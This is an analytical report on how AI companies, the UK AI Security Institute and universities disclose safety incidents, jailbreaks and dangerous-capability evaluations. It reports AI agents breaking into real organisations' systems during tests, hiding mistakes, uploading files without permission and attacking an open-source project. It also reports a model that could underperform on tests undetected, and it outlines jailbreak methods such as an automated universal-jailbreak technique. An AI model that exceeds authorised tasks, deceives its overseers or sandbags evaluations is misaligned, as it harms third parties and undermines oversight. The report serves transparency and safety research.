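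Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, soon found at least 12 other websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without authorisation. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI about related internal incidents that one of the company's staff had mentioned to Time magazine.

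On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. They included models hiding their mistakes and uploading files to public websites without asking. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes how OpenAI plans to handle future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer.

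These deadlines are better than none, but they are loosest for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, where outsiders have the most at stake. Employees who think OpenAI is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders, but if Reuters is right about the wiki, the company's leaders were the ones who kept quiet.

OpenAI's promise also matters because the law leaves gaps. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. The Next Web points out that the wiki doesn't clearly fit the EU code's categories either.

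### One tester's mistake at three companies

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google can be compared more closely because they had the same cause. Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July.

Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own records. It began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. It told Irregular and tried to contact the three victims on 27 July, then disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

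The earliest of these incidents had gone unnoticed since April. In four of the six runs, the model had written in its reasoning that the target was real, so the evidence was in Anthropic's logs, but nobody had looked for it. Without OpenAI's announcement, the evidence might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence of voluntary openness among the companies, because the two victims it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Still, keeping quiet would have been risky once Irregular and the victims knew. The disclosure also let Anthropic compare itself favorably with OpenAI, which it did at some length, arguing that its own case was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It declined to name the victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and withheld most of the transcripts to protect them. Both omissions seem fair, though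 they make it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's interpretation.

Meta published far less. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the first report, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said in a statement that its model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service, much as other companies' models had. Meta promised an investigation. Outsiders still don't know when the incident happened or who the victim was.

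Google waited longest to disclose its incidents. It confirmed all three only when the Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said it had contacted the affected organisations. According to the Journal's account, quoted by Willison (2026), Google saw no need to disclose the break-ins publicly because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, told The Verge that the model had "acted appropriately" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test*).

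Google's argument has some merit, since the victims knew and Irregular had already fixed the fault. But the model had guessed passwords to get into a real company's system, and outsiders could not judge whether that was appropriate. One of Anthropic's three models had also stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic reported that incident with the others. Cases where a model stops in time are useful evidence too, because readers would overestimate the danger if companies published only the cases where models carried on.

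These three companies learned of the same fault within days of each other. One published a detailed account in under a week, while another said nothing for about seven weeks. A company's own choices therefore seem to matter a great deal, and anyone who looked only at Anthropic, or only at Google, would badly misjudge company labs as a group.

### AISI's week

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped the tests within about an hour. It published a summary and a technical report a week later. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

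AISI admitted that it had set up some of the tasks wrongly, had no system for watching the agents in real time, and had been too slow to reconsider the risk of giving increasingly capable models open internet access. It declined interviews and didn't name the open-source project that an agent had tried to sabotage. It was still checking whether similar things had happened in earlier tests.

AISI was also less able to keep the incident secret than a lab whose agents leave few public traces. The agents had acted openly on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and a human volunteer had already rejected the malicious code. Staff at GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI also knew about the incident. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), another outside tester reported similar incidents on the same day. OpenAI (2026)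 published its own notice about the two testers' findings. The labs had probably agreed on the date, although none of them needed to publish so soon.

AISI's follow-up is stronger evidence of openness, because most of the publicity had passed by then. On 23 October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project. This drew fresh attention to misbehaviour by a model from Anthropic, which had refused to submit a newer model to AISI the month before. AISI could have let the matter drop if it had wanted to regain access by going easy on the company.

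### Who set the terms of the outside reviews?

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the same day that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page study, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had decided what the outside study could cover.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and METR concentrated on the week from 7 July. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated the breach. So no independent investigator examined why the sighting in May never reached the right people, or why staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. These are the most important questions for judging how well OpenAI handles warnings, and the public has only OpenAI's answers to them.

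OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from METR's public report. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except for removals disclosed in the public version.

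METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also disclosed, unusually, that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI gave the researchers more access than it had to. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly because they had complained of gaps in the data. They also corrected OpenAI's first account of what the agents were trying to do, so the review was much more than a formality. But it depended on OpenAI's goodwill throughout. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, can investigate a plane crash without the airline's permission and publish findings the airline dislikes.

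OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help a company keep an investigator's work confidential in a lawsuit.

Anthropic and AISI both said they planned to have METR review their incidents too. Anthropic promised access to all the transcripts, while AISI was still working out the scope. METR is well qualified, but it is risky to rely on a single nonprofit to check all the labs when it needs good relations with them.

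### Why is there no university case?

No university lab reported a comparable incident that summer. The most likely reason is that academics rarely have the means to cause one. AISI could switch off the developers' safety filters because it is a "trusted testing partner", but university groups normally test the public version of a model. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

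University groups also run far fewer tests. About one in 23,500 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. At that rate, a group that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of causing one. AISI's rate of unsanctioned behaviour was much higher, at 10 runs in 122, so an academic who gave a capable agent open internet access and a nearly impossible task might well have an incident.

An academic might also never find out about an incident. AISI has a security team that watches for unusual traffic, and Anthropic was able to search 141,006 transcripts, but a doctoral student testing an open-weight model may have neither the staff nor the tools for such checks. The lack of university cases is therefore decent evidence that university labs cause fewer serious incidents, but little evidence of how openly they would report one.

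Researchers outside the companies can still help expose incidents. The Nightingale collective didn't need access to OpenAI's systems because the agents had left their messages on public websites.

### Company misuse reports

Incidents like these are still fairly rare, and companies report much more regularly on misuse, where a customer deliberately uses a model to do harm. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced they had shut down accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to governments. OpenAI said that by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive users. Anthropic and Google publish similar reports.

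A company can approve a misuse report more easily than an incident report because someone else is at fault. The report shows the company catching a spy or a fraudster, and it also suggests that the company's model is powerful. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, in a few cases successfully. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and took about two months to publish, much longer than it took to report its own incidents in 2026.

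These reports do contain bad news. Anthropic admitted that the hackers had tricked Claude into helping them, partly by pretending to do legitimate security work. But some security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out technical details that would help other organisations check whether the same hackers had attacked them.

Company reports of misuse mostly describe selected cases. A company may say that it banned a network of accounts without saying how many suspicious accounts it investigated or how long each had been active, and it can't report misuse it failed to notice. A rise in reported cases might therefore reflect more misuse, better detection or a larger team writing reports. Companies could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing the same few totals every quarter, such as the number of accounts banned for hacking and the typical time before detection.

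Government and university labs have no equivalent to companies' misuse reports, since they have few or no customers to monitor. Counting misuse reports as incident reports would make companies look far more open than the other two sectors, but the difference would mostly reflect which labs sell a product.

### What the incident databases miss

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents from all sectors. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, takes submissions from the public, and its editors group news reports about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that draws on news stories and uses AI to write summaries.

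The databases work best when a released product visibly harms its users. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a typical entry. The victims know something has gone wrong and complain in public, so reporters can write about it without the company's help.

News-based databases include incidents inside a lab only after somebody discloses them. A search in June 2026 would have found nothing about Anthropic's break-ins in April or Google's in May. These databases also reflect the press's interests. A mishap at OpenAI gets worldwide coverage, while a similar one at a university might get none.

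Entry counts are unreliable even for famous cases. The OECD's monitor has two entries for Meta's incident, both dated 6 August. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model modified the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. For OpenAI, the monitor combined the wiki incident and the Hugging Face breach in a single entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026). It also logged a company reorganisation, in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), on the grounds that it could make future incidents more likely. A researcher would have to read and sort these entries by hand before using them to compare companies.

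Aviation has a better way of collecting near misses. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the US have been able to send confidential reports to NASA. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports. The aviation regulator normally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. AI labs could use a similar system for cases like Google's, in which a model stopped before doing harm, because staff could describe what happened without naming their employer. It would work less well for cases like the Hugging Face one, where so few companies could be responsible that removing the name would hide little.

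## Who discloses jailbreaks?

An incident report seldom helps anyone cause another incident, but anyone who reads a published jailbreak can use it. Keeping a jailbreak secret also has drawbacks, because customers go on trusting a safeguard that doesn't work and the developer has less reason to fix it quickly. Software companies have faced this dilemma for decades, and most proposals for handling jailbreaks borrow from their solution.

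### The software model

That solution is coordinated disclosure, which usually has four steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The company confirms the flaw, and the two sides agree how long the finder will wait before publishing. Ninety days is a common limit.
3. The company writes a patch and sends it to customers. If other companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator can warn all of them at once.
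4. The finder publishes the flaw and gets the credit. If the company has done nothing by the deadline, the finder can publish anyway.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. They want AI companies to adopt the system used for software, in which no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

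Jailbreaks don't fit this model well, partly because they can rarely be patched cleanly. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but an AI model learns its safeguards from examples, so a developer may block one version of an attack and miss the next. Google has said that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to some methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The problem is worse for open-weight models because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

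A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, like the strings that Zou and Kolter's team published in 2023. Longpre and Appel (2025) complain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report a flaw to only one developer, or to nobody.

It is often unclear whom to tell about a jailbreak. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers the disclosure policies of companies that sell AI products. Of the 264 companies studied, 36% had no policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks in one. Jailbreaks and hallucinations were the problems that companies most often declared out of scope.

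Companies have some reason to be choosy about which jailbreaks they disclose, because people use the word "jailbreak" for anything from getting a chatbot to swear to getting help with a nerve agent. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce gives developers advance notice of the few most severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. It treats most other bad behaviour by models as a separate category, where the rules of software security fit less well.

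The British government has cautiously backed the software model. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far that model could help with generative AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies thought that the new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks, could be useful. Professional Security reports that the post also suggested principles for running such programmes, drawing on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. The agencies warned that companies that aren't properly prepared might mishandle the reports they receive.

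### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only if the finder accepts a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). When OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws in March, it excluded jailbreaks and directed researchers to occasional private campaigns, which concern biological weapons. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five dangerous questions. Under its terms, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". OpenAI (2025) used the same clause for GPT-5.

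In July OpenAI (2026) made the biological bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000, but kept the NDA. For comparison, it now pays up to nearly $172,000 for an exceptional flaw in its conventional security, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

Anthropic's disclosure terms depend on the kind of jailbreak. Its public bug bounty covers flaws in its code and infrastructure. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but Anthropic provides an email address for reporting them. Under the bounty's rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, supports the finder's right to publish, and says it will never stop anyone from reporting a similar flaw to another company. However, the finder must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it.

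Anthropic has a private bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a clause in its non-disclosure agreement that bars participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. They add that neither this agreement nor OpenAI's is clear about whether someone who finds a jailbreak may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

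Since July 2026 Anthropic has also run an unpaid programme for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

| Programme | Does it take jailbreaks? | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | No | Not applicable |
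| OpenAI, biological bounty | Yes, from accepted applicants | No, because of the NDA |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | No, but gives an email address | Other flaws, after written confirmation |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Yes, from accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Yes, from anyone | Yes, at an agreed time |
| Google, AI reward programme | No | Not applicable |

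At Anthropic, a finder can get money or a right to publish, but not both, possibly because weapons jailbreaks are more dangerous to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the real reason is outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. The clause about resolved jailbreaks partly supports them, since a repaired flaw should be fairly safe to describe in outline. But if repairs are often partial, even an old jailbreak could help someone find a new one.

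Google doesn't pay people who report jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that jailbreaks were outside the scope of the new programme, although Google still encouraged people to report them through the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button, which produced no acknowledgement, and a legal form that promised no action. Neither had room to explain how a jailbreak worked. Using the thumbs-down button doesn't require signing an NDA, so someone who jailbreaks Gemini may be freer to publish than someone who joins OpenAI's bounty, but has a much worse chance of getting the flaw fixed before publication.

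Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. SpaceXAI instead provides an email address for reporting them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

A company may stop its own staff from publishing flaws they find in a rival's model, whether or not the rival's terms allow publication. DeepMind reportedly blocked one such paper about ChatGPT.

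The companies also decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners. One of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score for this, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is sensible for judging immediate danger, but the same weakness can get a lower score because its finder kept quiet. The scores would therefore be a poor guide to how good a company's safeguards are.

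### Dozens of flaws, few details

AISI finds jailbreaks under much better conditions than any bounty hunter. From May to August 2025 it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to unreleased prototypes and to versions of the models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally ban the testers' accounts. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and still others to retrain the classifiers that screen conversations.

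Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) appeared on the same day and lists five types of finding. Anthropic says it patched one group of flaws, and that it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak instead of just blocking that attack. It was still using a more recent universal jailbreak to improve its defences.

UK AISI left disclosure to the companies. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* contains no findings and refers readers to the two company posts, as does a statement from NIST. Three months later, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, put the total at "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreaks, again without details.

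Withholding the attacks themselves is easy to defend, but a list of how severe each flaw was, when AISI reported it and how long the repair took would probably be of little use to an attacker. Neither company published such a list, so readers can't tell whether the examples are typical or just the ones that turned out well. Still, the companies disclosed more in the two posts than NIST did about its 2024 red-teaming exercise, whose report it never released.

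Xander Davies of AISI's red team said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that jailbreaking is "actually pretty hard to track" from the outside. People have to piece together information from system cards, academic papers and boasts on social media.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing in September 2026, AISI lost its chance to get the safeguards changed before launch, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out.

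### The jailbreak AISI published

In February 2026 UK AISI made an exception and published a jailbreaking method under its own name. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, which worked against the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, with only one complete success.

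AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it and developed countermeasures, which they were still testing with AISI when the paper came out. AISI held back the text of the attacks, the code and some details of the method. To check that this was enough, it watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the method from the public paper, and concluded that the engineers would need to do substantial further research. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the method.

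AISI gave several reasons for publishing before a complete fix existed. The method exploits a general weakness of such classifiers, so a complete fix may never exist. Capable attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas. Other developers also needed to know about the best defence, which is to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

These are good reasons, and the risk was probably modest. An attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, and AISI ran its tests on accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer trying this would probably be banned long before succeeding.

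AISI published the attack after six weeks. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. So if a bounty hunter had found it under the NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, Anthropic could have kept it secret indefinitely.

### Two university cases

Academics who find a jailbreak independently usually aren't bound by a nondisclosure agreement, but they can't make a company respond. Two cases from 2025 had very different outcomes.

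In February 2025, Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach told Google that they could hijack its Gemini assistant. Google strengthened its defences before they published their findings in August. This process, called coordinated disclosure, is much the same for ordinary software.

In May 2025 Michael Fire, Lior Rokach and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel published a paper on a universal jailbreak that worked on several leading chatbots. They had contacted the developers first. Some didn't reply, and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes. The researchers judged many of the responses inadequate. They left the exact attack out of their paper, though its main idea had been online for more than seven months.

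The most likely explanation for the difference is who gets hurt. When someone hijacks an assistant, the victim is the company's own customer, and security teams know how to deal with that. Customers normally carry out jailbreaks themselves, on purpose. OpenAI's public safety bounty makes the same distinction, accepting hijackings but not jailbreaks. When CAISI found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

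Even the safe-harbour proposal wouldn't make companies answer academics' emails.

### Which approach gets flaws repaired?

Supporters of full publication argue that companies fix flaws that embarrass them, and that secrecy mostly protects companies because attackers find jailbreaks anyway. The second argument is somewhat convincing, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

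Publishing a jailbreak seems to get a company to block the particular example, but that does little to fix the underlying weakness. In 2023, Zou, Kolter and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shortly before publishing gibberish strings that could jailbreak the companies' models. The companies quickly blocked the published strings, but the researchers could generate new ones that still worked. Many models also remained vulnerable to the Ben-Gurion jailbreak months after the idea behind it became public. Publication did let other researchers study the 2023 attack and design defences against it.

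Those who favour withholding can point to the private reports from AISI and CAISI, which led to repairs within days or months. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the company's safeguards became substantially stronger during the work, and that by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose which successes to describe, and both had invited the testers. A private report to a company that hasn't asked for one can produce no visible result, as happened with Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI.

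He discovered the jailbreak in September 2025, began telling developers that month, and in 2026 published a general description without the prompt. By then Anthropic's newer models resisted it completely and SpaceXAI's Grok models had become much more resistant, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was still vulnerable. Keeping the details secret evidently didn't prevent improvement in this case. It is unclear whether his reports contributed, because the companies were strengthening their safeguards anyway and SpaceXAI never confirmed a fix.

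A company's willingness to fix a flaw seems to matter more than whether the finder publishes it. Fear of lawsuits may even give companies a reason to ignore reports. The strongest reaction to any jailbreak so far followed a private warning to officials about Fable 5. The warning led to the model's withdrawal and then to Anthropic's most open reporting programme. Few finders can count on a government to apply such pressure. Setting a publication deadline puts less pressure on a company, but anyone who hasn't signed an NDA can do it.

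### Nobody counts the reports

No one has published a figure for the share of reported jailbreaks that ever become public. The study by Piao and colleagues comes closest, but it covers companies' policies rather than what happened to the reports.

Counting would be difficult even with the companies' help, since there is no agreed unit. Beaumont's review credits AISI's work on biological safeguards with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and a contest to attack AI agents with finding 62,000. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how much less secure agents are, because thousands of attacks in a contest may exploit the same weakness, and one report from a specialist may describe a whole class of weaknesses.

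A central office could at least apply one definition to everyone. In 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose that a central body publish how many jailbreaks were reported for each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. Companies could publish these figures now without describing any attack.

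## Who publishes dangerous-capability evaluations?

A dangerous-capability evaluation helps to show how much harm someone could do with a model after using a jailbreak to get past its safeguards. Companies publish the most detailed evaluations, mainly in the system cards released with new models. The British government often names the models in its reports on hacking but hardly ever in its reports on biology. The American government mostly reports on Chinese models. The largest gap is in coverage of companies' unreleased models, which may get no public report at all.

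### What does a useful report contain?

A reader needs six facts to interpret a test result:

- the version of the model, since a company may go on changing it until launch
- whether the safeguards were on or off
- how much effort the testers allowed, in hours, attempts or computing
- the score
- how well human experts do on the same task
- the threshold, meaning the score at which the lab would start to treat the model as dangerous

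OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on TroubleshootingBench, a biology test of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures that aren't available online. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. A reader who saw only the lower figure would underestimate the model's capability by 15 points, and might think 48% was a poor result without the threshold or the experts' scores for comparison.

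Safeguards are the topic that companies have most often skipped. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for FAR.AI, examined the disclosures of leading companies. It found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, had no standard methods, and often published results too vague to help policymakers.

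If a model is tested with its safeguards on, a low score may mean only that it refused to answer, and it could still be dangerous if someone finds a jailbreak or steals it. A high score with the safeguards off exaggerates what an ordinary customer could do. Bowen and colleagues wanted governments to make companies give both results to approved official bodies.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several variants of an OpenAI model, some with safeguards and some without, for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It asked each variant for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders for dangerous sequences. The variants with full safeguards always refused. But an early variant rarely refused when OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that screen conversations, so the model itself was providing almost no protection. Testing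 only the variants with full safeguards would have missed this. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request.

### How complete are the system cards?

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model, and the card covers most of the six points. For several biology tests, OpenAI gives results for both the ordinary model and a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Removing the refusals made little difference in these tests. When asked to predict which bat coronaviruses could enter which mammals' cells, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, both well below the 0.75 threshold. The ordinary model did slightly better on a test about a human protein.

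OpenAI chose some of its thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says this was difficult and expects to change them. Three of the four main tests for its highest level of biological danger were new. OpenAI had good reasons to retire two older tests. In one of them, some intermediate versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that only one of the five possible answers was right. But when a company replaces its tests, readers cannot compare the new model with the old one.

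OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the top level on the company's scale. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general instruction. In one test, OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no further guidance. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version.

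OpenAI describes the effort in this test well but withholds the browser's name because some copies may still be vulnerable. That precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Irregular also tested the model for OpenAI and got less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Readers of the card therefore had to rely mainly on OpenAI's word for the most alarming part of the rating. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate, since the rating obliged it to add safeguards, although a reputation for hacking ability can also attract customers.

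The card also has a finding that makes low scores harder to trust. Astra could do badly on a test without getting caught when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI saw these results mainly under artificial conditions, and they don't mean that Astra underperformed in the tests on the card. Still, any sign that the model recognised the test may belong on the list as a seventh item.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) raised the same worry in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores had fallen slightly on some biology tests and wondered whether the model was holding back, though he admitted that this was mostly a general fear. He also credited OpenAI with plainly reporting that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, a problem that had led the company to adjust them.

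Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a trial of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections.

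Google was slower that spring. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published the model card about three weeks later. The first version of the card included very little about dangerous capabilities. In November 2025 Google published a separate, much fuller report on the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 3 Pro. A company's reporting can improve this much within a year, so these older documents are a poor guide to whether Google or Anthropic is more open now.

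The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a broader comparison. In the December 2025 edition, the average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may be due to the researchers changing the questions and adding companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The index is also only a rough guide to how openly companies report dangerous capabilities, since many of its points are for disclosing things like training data and computing power. IBM's models are much less capable than OpenAI's, so IBM has fewer alarming results to disclose and fewer technical secrets that rivals would want. Its high score is good evidence that a company can be open about how it builds a model, but not that it would be equally open about a model that could break into a browser.

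### Models that stay inside the company

Companies tie system cards to releases, and California's law does much the same, so a model that is kept inside the company may never get one. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after it did badly in tests of whether it behaved as intended. The public learned of its failings in September from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI published a safety report on another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

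Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the safe decision, and customers don't need a system card for a product they can't buy. But other labs could learn more from this model, which failed, than from the one that passed. If a change in training made Astra more deceptive, for example, a rival might make the same change without knowing the danger.

Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in internal tests. If this is right, the most worrying capabilities are in models without system cards. Companies publish test results mainly when they release a model, so a company that cancels a release because of a frightening result can more easily keep that result private. California officials may learn something about such models from confidential summaries of the risks from internal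 use, but the public won't see those summaries.

Companies can publish a danger rating before the full card, without revealing anything useful to attackers. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-6 Astra, announcing that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model's hacking ability. In another update before the launch, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These announcements are only weak evidence that OpenAI would be as open about a model it had decided not to sell.

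### What does the British government publish?

AISI's blog is the closest thing to a public record of a government lab's evaluations. AISI published 23 posts in 2024, 33 in 2025 and 41 in 2026 up to 26 October. Most of the 97 posts concern methods, grants, partnerships or research on other subjects. The table counts only the posts that report how well AI models did at hacking or in biology and chemistry.

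| Field | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0 | 0 | 4 named, 5 not named |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 0 | 1 not named |
| Both | 2 named, 1 not named | 1 not named | 0 |

A post counts as "named" if its title or summary identifies the model, and as "not named" if the model is identified only later in the text. Some posts are hard to classify, and another reader might classify one or two of them differently.

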